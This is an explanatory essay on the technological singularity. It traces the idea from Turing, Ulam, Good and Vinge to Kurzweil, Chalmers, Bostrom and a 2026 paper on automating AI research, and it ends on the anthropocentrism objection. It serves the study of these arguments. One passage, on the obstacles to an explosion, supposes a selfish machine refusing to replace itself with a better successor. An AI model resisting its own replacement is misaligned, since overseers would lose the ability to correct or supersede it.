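# The technological singularity: the intelligence-explosion argument, the charge of anthropocentrism, and rival accounts of technological change

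## What the singularity means and where the idea came from

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which technological change becomes so fast, or so alien, that nobody can predict human affairs beyond it. In most versions, artificial intelligence (AI) brings it about. People build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, that machine designs an even better one, and the process accelerates until machines far surpass human intelligence. This process is called the intelligence explosion, and it results in a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best human performance in practically every intellectual task.

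In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, often because its value grows without limit. Physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole, where the equations of general relativity break down in a similar way. Writers on technology borrowed the word loosely and, over about fifty years, attached it to several different claims.

### From Turing to Kurzweil

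The worry that machines might surpass us predates the term "singularity". Turing's 1951 talk for the BBC's Third Programme, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, was mostly about whether a computer could imitate a brain. He thought it could, given enough storage and the right program, if a brain is a sort of machine. Near the end he discussed why people dislike the idea. A thinking machine "might think more intelligently than we do, and then where should we be?" Even if people kept such machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, he expected the species to feel "greatly humbled". He thought that if the danger came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years. He compared it to the chance that pigs or rats might supersede us, but he did not describe a runaway growth in machine intelligence or ask what the machines would do next.

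The word appeared seven years later in an obituary, *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann, his friend and fellow mathematician, about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live. These gave the impression of nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on as before. The remark is a single sentence in a long memoir, and Ulam did not mention intelligent machines or make clear which of the two men chose the word. The remark added the idea that the acceleration leads to a limit beyond which familiar life does not continue.

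The statistician I. J. Good proposed the mechanism, an intelligence explosion. Good (1962) imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Spending many times as much would probably produce one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and a little more money would produce "the baby Newton and better". People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one, which he expected to bring "an explosive development in science". He published the widely quoted version three years later in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Designing machines is an intellectual activity, he reasoned, so a machine that surpassed people in all intellectual activities would design better machines than people can. He guessed that the first such machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry,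 but he wrote of the machines it would go on to design, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He wanted the first one built soon because he thought human survival depended on it.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, applied Ulam's word "singularity" to Good's intelligence explosion. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it could come from intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it he foresaw only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed",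 and he suspected that von Neumann had still been thinking of ordinary progress.

Vinge added to Good's argument the claim that foresight would fail at the singularity, where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He reported that science-fiction writers had already run into this problem, since their most careful extrapolations now ended in something they could not describe. He also quoted in full Good's best-known sentence, in which Good called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people would ever have to make, provided that it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. Later writers often omit that proviso when they quote Good, as the philosopher David Chalmers did when he set out the argument for academic readers (Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*).

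The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea. His book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) defines the singularity as a future period, in the first half of this century, when technological change will be so rapid and its effects so deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. According to MIT Libraries' *Year 145* (2011), a short notice of the book, he bases this prediction on the claim that information technology grows exponentially and at a predictable pace, so that the twenty-first century will see about twenty thousand years of progress instead of a hundred. In Good's account, machines leave people behind, and Vinge's essay announces the end of the human era, but Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines until most "human" intelligence is non-biological.

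Chalmers collected the dates that several of these authors gave. Good's was 2000. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who did much to organise the later movement, named 2021 in a 1996 essay that he afterwards marked obsolete. Vinge's window ends in 2030, the year by which Kurzweil expected human-level AI.

### Three claims under one name

The word "singularity" refers to more than one prediction. Yudkowsky (2007) complained that people were mashing three of them into "Singularity paste". He separated them and gave a modest core claim and a strong claim for each.

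He called the first accelerating change. Technology helps people develop more technology, so change is faster today than it was 500 years ago, and was faster then than 5,000 years ago. People who expect roughly as much change in the next few decades as in the last few will therefore expect too little. In the strong version, the acceleration follows smooth, typically exponential curves, which forecasters can use to predict roughly when a given technology will arrive. Kurzweil is the leading advocate.

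Vinge's claim is known as the event horizon. He argues that human brains have produced all technological progress so far, so once something smarter exists, the future will differ in kind from the past. In the strong version of the claim, nobody can predict that future at all. Yudkowsky illustrated the strong version with IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, whose moves you could predict only if you played chess as well as it did. But this example does not establish total unpredictability, because a spectator who could not predict Deep Blue's individual moves could still have reasonably predicted that it would beat him.

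The intelligence explosion, which Good proposed and Yudkowsky favours, is a feedback loop. Intelligence produces technology, which may in turn raise intelligence. The strong version requires each improvement to set off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement sets off 0.9 others on average, the total comes to about ten (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on) and the process dies out. At 1.1, the sum grows without bound, and the process continues until physical limits or something else stops it.

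Accelerating change, a horizon beyond which people cannot predict events, and an intelligence explosion can each occur without the other two. Suppose that research speeds up every decade because the world trains more researchers and gives them better instruments, but no mind ever surpasses the cleverest people alive today. That is accelerating change alone, and it is close to Vinge's glut of riches. Now suppose that technology advances at a constant pace, and that after two centuries biologists produce a few people far brighter than anyone before them, who find no way to produce more people like themselves. Their projects might baffle everyone else, which would create a horizon without acceleration or a loop of self-improvement. Finally, an explosion could begin after decades of slowing progress, once a laboratory crosses the necessary threshold. If the machines kept a purpose that people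 had given them and understood, outsiders could foresee the general result, so the explosion need not create a horizon.

The core claims support one another, as Yudkowsky granted, but the strong claims conflict. Extending Moore's law (the regular doubling in the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of superhuman AI to make a forecast for 2099 contradicts the strong event horizon claim, which rules out such forecasts. It also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion claim, which holds that progress stops following the old curve once faster minds take over the work.

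One writer can make more than one of the three kinds of claim in Yudkowsky's division. Vinge makes all three in his essay, where he begins with the acceleration of the twentieth century, adopts Good's idea of an intelligence explosion and concludes that prediction fails. Chalmers instead distinguished a loose sense of the word, in which ever faster change has unpredictable consequences, from a strict sense, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. He kept the word for a moderate "core" sense, which is Good's explosion with or without the infinity. The loose usage is still common. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity", and described the change as one continuing exponential with no decisive tipping point. In Yudkowsky's division, that is a claim about accelerating change, and it leaves open whether an intelligence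 explosion has begun.

### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, so its doubling time stays fixed. Popular writing often uses "exponential" more loosely. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises with the quantity's size, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. Logistic growth follows an S-shaped curve that begins almost exponentially, then slows as the quantity nears a ceiling. If *x* is the quantity, *r* a constant and *K* the ceiling, the speed of growth is *rx* for an exponential curve, *rx*² for the simplest hyperbolic curve and *rx*(1 − *x*/*K*) for a logistic one.

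The curves in the table all start at 1 and reach 2 after ten years. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 16.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| 19 | 3.7 | 20 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 4.0 | no finite value | 3.8 |
| 40 | 16 | – | 9.3 |
| 100 | 1,024 | – | 15.9 |

Only the hyperbolic curve contains a mathematical singularity. Its formula here is 1/(1 − *t*/20), where *t* is the year, so at year 20 it requires dividing by zero. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before: the first takes ten years, the second five, and the third two and a half, so infinitely many fit into twenty years. The exponential curve becomes enormous, but its value is finite at every date.

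Kurzweil's exponential therefore has no singularity in the strict sense, and no special moment either. He places the present near the "knee" of the curve, where a mostly horizontal line becomes a mostly vertical one. But an exponential grows at the same percentage rate throughout, and where the knee appears depends on the scale of the axes. On a chart that ends fifty years later, the knee appears further to the right.

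What Chalmers calls the speed explosion is a truly hyperbolic account of growth. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that computers do the designing. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The computers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings occur within four years. Chalmers noted that this is physically impossible. The date on which such a formula reaches infinity is best read as a date by which the formula must already have failed. He thought a weaker form of the argument survived, because human thinking is probably nowhere near the physical limits, and a process could go far beyond human thinking before reaching those limits.

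At year 15 the logistic and exponential values in the table differ by only about two per cent, so a forecaster with measurements from the first fifteen years could hardly tell which curve he was on. The Extropians, a group of technological optimists active in the 1990s, once defined the singularity in a way that fits the logistic curve, as the time when technological development is fastest, just before it starts to slow. In the table that moment falls around year 36. Yudkowsky objected that this definition came with no argument.

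### Recursive self-improvement and superintelligence

Recursive self-improvement is the mechanism of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI system's output makes its successors better at improving AI. A program that helps engineers lay out one chip has improved a machine, but the process becomes recursive only when the machines built on that chip do more to improve the next generation than their predecessors could.

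In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, the research group Forethought distinguishes feedback loops that run through better software, better chip technology and greater chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays because it only requires training a new model, and Forethought expects AI to automate it first. Chip production has the longest delays because it requires building factories. An explosion might need only the software loop or all three, and its pace would differ accordingly.

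The supposed result is superintelligence, which Chalmers defined as a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman intelligence. A mind like ours that ran much faster would have "weak superhumanity", while strong superhumanity would involve a difference in the quality of thought. He doubted that speed alone could produce the strong kind, since a thousand years of a dog's thinking, run quickly, might never produce a human insight. Chalmers also distinguished speed from intelligence, and pointed out that either could grow explosively without the other.

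### A movement, then an academic subject

In the 1990s much of the discussion took place on mailing lists. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated Vinge's essay on the Extropians' list for two weeks, starting with whether people could understand posthuman minds at all. Vinge and Yudkowsky both joined in. In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, which was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The institute came to focus on reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion, the aim that Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues give in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. It also held a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006 to 2012.

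Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis announced Singularity University in 2009 as a private, unaccredited institute that would teach leaders to apply "exponential technologies" to large human problems. The two institutions shared the word "singularity" but little doctrine. The first prepared for Good's explosion as a hazard, while Singularity University taught Kurzweil's acceleration as an opportunity.

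Academics were slow to take up the idea. One early exception, Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), outlined a case for superhuman AI within the first third of this century. When the Singularity Summit invited Chalmers to speak in 2009, he found that most of the discussion since Good had taken place on internet forums, in popular books and at the Singularity Institute's workshops. He suspected that the subject's speculative flavour had put academics off, and thought this a shame. His 2010 paper in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* restated the argument as numbered premises and a conclusion, so that an opponent would have to say which premise was false. Springer then published *Singularity Hypotheses*, a volume of essays and commentaries dated 2012 and edited by Amnon Eden, James Moor, Johnny Søraker and Eric Steinhart.

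In a chapter of that volume written with Anna Salamon, Muehlhauser (2012) defined intelligence as the efficient pursuit of an agent's preferences across many domains, partly to escape the objection that talk of the singularity relies on human-centred notions of intelligence. Anthropocentrism, the general name for this fault, means treating human beings as the measure, turning point or goal of a process that may have no such centre. The suspicion is easy to understand, because Good defined his machine by comparison with "any man however clever", and Vinge dated the change from the moment when something surpasses us.

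Other critics start from theories of technology. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and largely dictates social change. Vinge came close to this view when he wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He argued that the advantages of automation are so great that a law against it would merely hand them to somebody else. Historians and sociologists of technology have often replied that institutions and interests determine what people build and how fast. Big history studies the cosmos, life and humanity as one continuous history, in which the arrival of machine intelligence might be one transition among many.

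## The argument for an intelligence explosion

Good fitted his argument into three sentences. Written out in steps, it has four premises and two conclusions, which begin with "therefore":

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. Therefore the ultraintelligent machine will design machines better than any person can.
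4. A machine that designs better than its makers can design a machine better than itself, and so can each machine after it.
5. The machines will use this ability.
6. Therefore ever better machines will follow one another, and human intelligence will fall far behind.

Good's definition implies that the machine is a better designer than people are. Chalmers supplied the argument that it could then design a machine better than itself. People designed the machine, so it is no better than the best machine people can design. If it designs better than people do, it can design a machine better than that best one, and therefore better than itself.

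This reasoning covers only one step. A machine then designs the next machine, and the series continues only if each new machine is also a better designer than the one before. Good assumed that each would be. He also compared his machine with the cleverest individual, although it has to outdo the combined work of all the engineers who built it.

Good argued only roughly for the premise that people will build an ultraintelligent machine. He thought they would more likely than not do so before the end of the twentieth century. B. V. Bowden, an early British writer on computers, had objected that nobody needs a machine with a man's intelligence, because people can make new brains more easily in the usual way. Good granted that a machine of ordinary ability would not pay, but guessed that its builders could have an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. If he was right, they would have little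 reason to stop at human level.

### From AI to AI++

Chalmers divided the long jump in Good's opening premise into stages. He used "AI" for a system that matches or exceeds the average person, "AI+" for one that outdoes the cleverest person alive, and "AI++" for superintelligence. His argument has three premises:

- **Equivalence:** AI will exist within centuries.
- **Extension:** if AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
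- **Amplification:** if AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades.

Superintelligence then arrives within centuries, roughly speaking. Each premise applies only if nothing stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers called anything that stops them a defeater, such as a nuclear war or an effective ban. He kept the definition narrow because the conclusion would be nearly trivial if anything that prevented a singularity counted as a defeater.

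He chose generous dates deliberately. In 2010 he wrote that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, because he thought the missing algorithms were a bigger obstacle than hardware. He thought there was a more than 50% chance that it would arrive before 2100.

Two arguments support the equivalence premise. One is that the brain is a machine whose parts obey laws, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to do it faster. Several philosophers have denied that a computer could emulate a brain, or that an emulation would have a mind. Most of these denials do not refute the argument, because Chalmers measured intelligence purely by behaviour. A system that designs better machines counts as intelligent whether or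 not it understands anything, and it need not be a conventional computer. Chalmers conceded that human-level AI might be impossible if something non-physical in the mind steers behaviour and nobody can reproduce it.

The extension premise depends on how people produce the first AI. Chalmers called a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but it is not extendible, because improving the process of conception does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation is not extendible either, because copying a brain more accurately does not make it more intelligent. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution all look extendible, since engineers can usually improve a program, a learning algorithm or a process of selection. Even if emulation came first, Chalmers expected emulated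 researchers on fast hardware to help people find an extendible method. People might also enhance their own brains, but he suspected that the biological core would limit the improvement.

Chalmers argued for the amplification premise by mathematical induction. Let AI₀ be the people who build the first AI+, let AI₁ be that machine, and let AI₂ be the machine that AI₁ builds. Let δ be the ratio of AI₁'s intelligence to that of its makers. If every machine can build a successor that exceeds it by the same ratio, the *n*th machine has δⁿ times human intelligence. Suppose that δ is 1.1, a gain of 10 per cent per generation, and that superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence. The 49th machine is then superintelligent, because 1.1⁴⁹ is about 107.

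The result depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Machines that improve by equal percentages on one scale would improve by equal steps on a logarithmic version of it, and the claim of proportionate gains would fail. Chalmers therefore restricted the argument to scales that fit our ordinary sense of "far more intelligent than a human".

The crucial assumption, which he called the proportionality thesis, is that when a system's intelligence rises, its ability to design intelligent systems rises at least in proportion. The thesis has to hold only for one type of system that people can build, and only for the number of generations required, 49 in the example. He offered little support for it. He observed that Turing's advantage over the average person in design ability was relatively small, but made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. But Turing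 also had training and colleagues that the average person lacked, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of his ability.

An intelligence explosion need not begin at human level. A much less intelligent system could start one if it could improve itself, and its successors would pass human level on the way to superintelligence. Chalmers thought people were the clearest example of a starting point, but he did not claim they were the only possible one. That concession is relevant to the charge that the argument puts human beings at the centre.

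Chalmers also restated the argument without the word "intelligence", for readers who doubt that intelligence is a single quantity. This version starts with an ability *G*, such as programming, and assumes that systems with more *G* are proportionately better at building systems that have it. If people can build a system with more *G* than they have, *G* will explode. Another ability *H* that people care about, such as some kind of scientific reasoning, will explode too, provided that a large enough rise in *G* always brings some rise in *H*. This link is easier to believe for science than for wisdom or happiness, and Chalmers treated it as an open question for each ability. He noted that a brilliant designer need not be happy itself but might be able to build systems that are.

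### The speed explosion in numbers

This argument does not establish how quickly intelligence would grow. If each generation spends two years designing its successor, 49 generations take 98 years, which is too slow to count as an explosion. The expectation of rapid growth comes from a separate argument, the speed explosion, in which each doubling of computing speed means that the next two years' worth of research takes half as much calendar time. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published it in 1985, and Yudkowsky condensed it in 1996. Chalmers combined the two arguments by supposing that each generation is also 10 per cent more intelligent than the last.

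| Generation | Research time (years) | Calendar time (years) | Total elapsed (years) | Speed | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2× | 1.10× |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4× | 1.21× |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 8× | 1.33× |
| 4 | 2 | 0.25 | 3.75 | 16× | 1.46× |
| 10 | 2 | 0.004 | 3.996 | 1,024× | 2.59× |

The calendar intervals form a geometric series, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, whose sum is 2/(1 − ½) = 4.

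The sum is correct only if every doubling takes the same amount of research. If each doubling instead requires one and a half times as much work as the last, the calendar intervals shrink by only a quarter each time, and the sum is eight years. If each requires twice as much, every doubling takes two years, and the series has no finite sum.

The machines must also do all the work at their own speed. If a factory takes three months to make the chips for each generation, that delay stays fixed while the research time shrinks towards zero. Speed would eventually double about every three months, which is very fast but only exponential growth.

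Chalmers accepted that physical limits would also cut the series short. Suppose that in his example speed stops rising after ten doublings, at 1,024 times the human rate, while every two years of research still bring a 10 per cent gain in intelligence. Each later generation then takes about seventeen hours, and the hundredfold gain arrives less than a month after the four-year mark. If speed stops rising at only eight times the human rate, the same gain takes fifteen years. A fast explosion therefore requires intelligence to keep rising at the same rate per year of research, but it does not require infinite speed.

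### Why proponents expect a fast rise

Proponents argue that software has advantages over brains, many of which Muehlhauser and Salamon listed in their 2012 chapter. The skull limits the size of a brain, but a program can use as much hardware as its owners can buy. Signals travel faster through circuits than along nerves. Neurons fire slowly, so the brain relies on huge numbers of them working in parallel and cannot carry out a long chain of steps as rapidly as a computer can. Good had guessed that computers would reach a pulse rate perhaps a million times the brain's, though he thought his machine would still have to be "ultraparallel".

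The other advantages on their list come from the mind being software. Its owners can copy it in the time it takes to install it on more hardware, whereas a new human expert takes decades to raise and train. Programmers, or the system itself, can edit the code, test the change and undo it if it fails. Copies with the same goals could cooperate without many of the disputes that slow human organisations, and a machine might also reason with fewer human biases.

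Copying may matter most for the pace of AI research. A company that had one program as good as its best engineer could soon run thousands of copies. The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, a campaign group's account of the idea, points out that automated researchers could also work around the clock. But a thousand copies would probably not do a thousand times as much useful research, because they would share the same blind spots and some experiments cannot start until others have finished.

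Bostrom reduced the question of pace to a ratio in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which Brundage (2015) judged clearer and more rigorous than earlier work on the subject:

*rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance*

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into making a system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort. When it is high, a lot of effort brings little improvement. At first, human engineers supply nearly all the effort. Bostrom was interested in what happens once the system itself supplies most of it. From then on, every gain in intelligence also adds to the effort behind the next gain.

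Suppose the system supplies all the effort, in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance is inversely proportional to intelligence, intelligence grows hyperbolically. If recalcitrance rises faster than intelligence, each year's gain is smaller than the last. Bostrom thought recalcitrance might be low around human level, partly because of what he called a hardware overhang. By the time somebody finds the right software, enough computers may already exist to run many copies of it or run it very fast.

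The ratio works as a definition, so no measurement could refute it. It is useful because it separates optimisation power from the difficulty of the remaining problems, which people easily confuse. Evidence that AI systems do more and more of the research concerns only optimisation power, and does not show whether the remaining problems are getting harder even faster.

### The obstacles Chalmers allowed

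Chalmers did not think he had a conclusive answer to any of the main ways the explosion might fail to happen. One is that humans are already near the upper limit of possible intelligence. If the limit lies exactly at human level, the extension premise is false and nobody will ever build AI+. If it lies a little higher, AI+ is possible but the amplification premise is false. Chalmers replied that it would be surprising if evolution had stopped so close to the limit.

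A subtler version of this objection is that we are at a local peak, where any small change would make us less intelligent. He thought this unlikely because intelligence can vary along so many dimensions and designers, unlike evolution, can switch directly to a very different design.

More intelligent minds might also be possible but beyond our ability to build. That too would defeat the extension premise, since people would reach human-level AI and get no further. Chalmers found it implausible that our abilities would reach their limit at exactly that point. He thought people could probably improve on whatever brains or programs they had reproduced.

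Chalmers regarded diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious of the obstacles to self-improvement itself. If returns diminish, the proportionality thesis fails, and the amplification premise loses its support. In his example, a 10 per cent gain in intelligence leads to a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The machines would keep improving forever, but they would never be more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the people who started the process. Design ability might also fail to keep pace with intelligence, since a more intelligent system need not be a better engineer. He answered that a modest gain in intelligence combined with a very large gain in speed would still produce some of the effects of an explosion.

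A further obstacle is that machines might improve themselves without gaining the abilities that matter. Their programming ability might explode while their ability to do science or make peace does not. In the version of the argument that avoids the word "intelligence", this would mean that *G* and *H* are not linked. Chalmers suspected that enough abilities would rise together to make an explosion interesting.

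Lack of motive, disaster and deliberate prevention contradict none of the three premises, because each premise includes the condition that no defeater occurs. The argument could therefore be sound even if they all occurred, but they would undermine the prediction that superintelligence will arrive. War or an accident could end technological progress, or the machines could run out of energy or money, as most feedback loops in nature eventually exhaust some resource. Governments could also forbid the research. When Chalmers discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the United States would not try to prevent superintelligence, because a foreign power would then probably develop it first.

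The machines might also decline to build their successors. Good remarked in 1962 that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a much better one. In his 1965 paper he recalled a science-fiction story about a machine that refused for this reason, and replied that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. Chalmers considered a different reply, that one AI+ would be enough if it greatly valued creating better ones. He thought this might well be right if that system came first, but that other AI+ systems might be able to control it if it came later.

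He concluded that motivational obstacles were the likeliest to stop an explosion, though it was far from obvious to him that anything would.

### An automated workforce in place of a single machine

Chan, Winter and colleagues presented a prominent version of the argument in September 2026, in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They argue that AI could soon take over most, and possibly all, of the work of an AI company's research staff, and that this might set off an explosion. The twenty-two authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of its rival Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion by its pace, as a dramatic acceleration in which AI compresses years of AI progress into months or less, and their definition doesn't mention human-level intelligence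 or infinity.

The feedback loop they examine runs through software alone, where the delays are shortest. As AI systems get better at research, they add to the company's effective workforce. This larger workforce produces AI systems that are better or cheaper to run, which enlarge the workforce again.

Chan and colleagues estimate how large that workforce could be on the computers that one company already has. OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens a day, tokens being the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. On a set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly one working day. At that rate, OpenAI's daily output would equal the work of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of researchers the leading companies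 employ. The estimate in effect quantifies Bostrom's hardware overhang. It holds only if AI systems reach expert level and cost about as much to run as today's systems do.

The best-studied factor that might slow the loop is diminishing returns. In fields from agriculture to computer hardware, steady progress has required more and more researchers. Chan and colleagues use a number, *r*, to compare the growth in research labour with the growing difficulty of the problems once AI does all the research. Progress fades if *r* is below 1 and accelerates if it is above 1.

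Chan and colleagues take their values from Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates for three subfields of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9. With the averages of these estimates, each doubling of software quality takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes four and a half months, nine doublings take about seventeen months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as today. The doubling times form a series like Solomonoff's, but they shrink more slowly. If the series continued for ever, software quality would become infinite after about nineteen months, and they acknowledge that the model breaks down at that extreme.

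The figure of seventeen months is much less certain than the arithmetic makes it look. For two of the three subfields, the 90 per cent range for *r* extends below 1, where no acceleration occurs. Computing power also grew rapidly in the years the historical data cover, so some gains attributed to software may have come from hardware, which would make the estimates of *r* too high. But most estimates leave out the improvements companies make to a model after its main training, an omission that would make them too low.

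The evidence on computing power, which researchers need to test their ideas, is mixed. If useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that an explosion through software alone is impossible. If small experiments can reliably predict what works at large scale, it may be possible. Chan and colleagues leave the question open because there is too little data.

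Training time is another possible limit. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and a wait of fixed length invalidates the four-year sum in the speed explosion. Companies can avoid some of the wait by improving an existing model repeatedly, or by learning to train with less computation, but nobody knows how much these methods will help. There is also no good data on which research tasks will be hard to automate, or on how much those tasks would slow the rest.

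A shortage of training data would threaten Chalmers's extension premise. Much of AI's progress has come from training on text and demonstrations that people produced, and people may have little to demonstrate to a system that surpasses them. A method could therefore be extendible only up to human level. With newer methods, a model makes many attempts and learns from the ones that succeed. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can quickly check the result. AI research shares some of this advantage. In biology, feedback may require slower and more expensive experiments.

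Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from automated research are not yet large enough to start an intelligence explosion, but that the gains from newer systems are probably approaching that level. They want governments to prepare, beginning with standard reports from companies on how far they have automated their research.

Good's machine surpasses everyone at everything before the explosion begins, so no part of the work requires people. The automated workforce, by contrast, takes over tasks gradually alongside human researchers, and the tasks it cannot do may slow the whole effort. It can also grow without any individual system becoming more intelligent, because more efficient software lets a company run more copies on the same chips. Good might not have made much of this difference in number, since he wrote in 1962 that if machines communicated closely enough, whether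 they counted as one or several would be a matter of definition. But Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even a vast number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius. If so, more copies will not be enough, and the explosion will depend, as it did for Good, on each generation of machines being able to design a more intelligent one.

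## The objection that the argument puts human intelligence at the centre

Good defined his ultraintelligent machine by comparison with the cleverest person, and Chalmers measured AI, AI+ and AI++ against people. Critics have drawn three complaints from this. The first is that nothing special happens when a machine passes human level. The second is that minds cannot be ranked on a single scale, so there is no human level to pass. The third is that intelligence belongs to groups, and that a lone mind, human or artificial, is the wrong thing to measure. A critic can hold any one of these and reject the others, and each challenges a different part of the argument.

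### Human level as a tipping point

The best-known complaint about the idea of a human level is in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) by Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales. Walsh quoted a 2002 article in which Bostrom predicted that human-level AI would quickly lead to something greater, after a brief period in which people and machines were roughly matched. Walsh asked which human level Bostrom meant. Human ability covers a range on a spectrum that runs from cockroaches through mice to people. A machine might have to surpass the average person before runaway growth began, or it might have to surpass the cleverest person who ever lived.

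Walsh then appealed to the history of science. Copernicus showed that the universe does not revolve around the earth, and Darwin showed that we differ little from the apes. Walsh expected AI to show that human intelligence is nothing special either. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson similarly denies that humans are the culmination of cosmic history. Walsh therefore saw no reason for the growth of machine intelligence to take off when machines overtake us, though he allowed that some other level might be a tipping point. He did not doubt that machines would surpass people, and in 2016 he thought this was only thirty or forty years away.

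Past mistakes about humanity's central place are weak evidence about whether human intelligence is a threshold. The earth is not the centre of the universe, but it is still the only planet on which anyone has found life. Similarly, people could be ordinary animals in most respects but unusual in their ability to design new intelligence. Proponents say that people are the only creatures on the planet with this ability, and that what they design will not have to wait for reproduction and evolution.

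Walsh replied that this defence "supposes its conclusion". It assumes that people are clever enough to design a machine that can start the process, which is the point in dispute. This criticism is fair when human uniqueness is the whole case, but less fair to Chalmers, who argued separately for the premise that people will build human-level AI. Walsh's second objection, which is harder to answer, is that even if people can design a superhuman machine, it may not be clever enough to set off a singularity.

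Good's argument does not depend on a special human level. It refers to people because they currently design the machines, and a machine has to design better than its designers to surpass them. If a cleverer species designed the machines, a machine would have to surpass that species, and the reasoning would be the same. Chalmers allowed that a system well below human level could start an explosion if it could improve itself. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, put the threshold at "a critical level of self-improvement capability", wherever that lies. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) likewise describes the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution.

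Nobody knows where this threshold is. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, a point-by-point reply to Walsh, Yampolskiy (2017) guessed that it is around human level but could not rule out a lower one. He also gave a reason it might be higher. Human programmers have access to their own source code, in the form of DNA, and still do not understand how it produces their intelligence, so a machine with human ability might understand itself no better.

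Yampolskiy nevertheless denied that bias explains the focus on human-level intelligence. He relied on the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a person with unlimited time and paper can compute exactly the functions that a Turing machine, an idealised computer, can compute. He took this to mean that people are equivalent to a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. Universality is a mathematical property, so appealing to it does not show bias towards humans. But ordinary computers are also universal, apart from their limited memory, and those of the 1950s did not begin to improve themselves, so universality cannot be what makes the human level special.

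Everitt and colleagues answered Walsh differently, with a scheme from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. Evolution produced both the hardware and the software of bacteria. It also produced human bodies, but people can improve their own software, as a child does by going to school. An artificial general intelligence (AGI), which equals or exceeds people at a wide variety of intellectual tasks, could have both its hardware and its software redesigned, which might let it change at unprecedented speed. The scheme gives a reason to expect rapid change from machines, but not to expect that change to begin at human level. Engineers can already redesign every part of a pocket calculator, but how well a system can do the redesigning itself remains an open question.

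Being a better designer than people is also not enough to make progress accelerate, as a commenter called antigonus explained under lukeprog's LessWrong post *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* (2011). Let *f*(*x*, *y*) be the expected time that a designer of intelligence *x* needs to build a machine of intelligence *y*. If cleverer designers are better designers, *f* falls as *x* rises and *y* stays fixed. But an explosion requires that *f*(*x*, *x* + 1), the expected time a designer needs to build a machine one step more intelligent than itself, fall as *x* rises.

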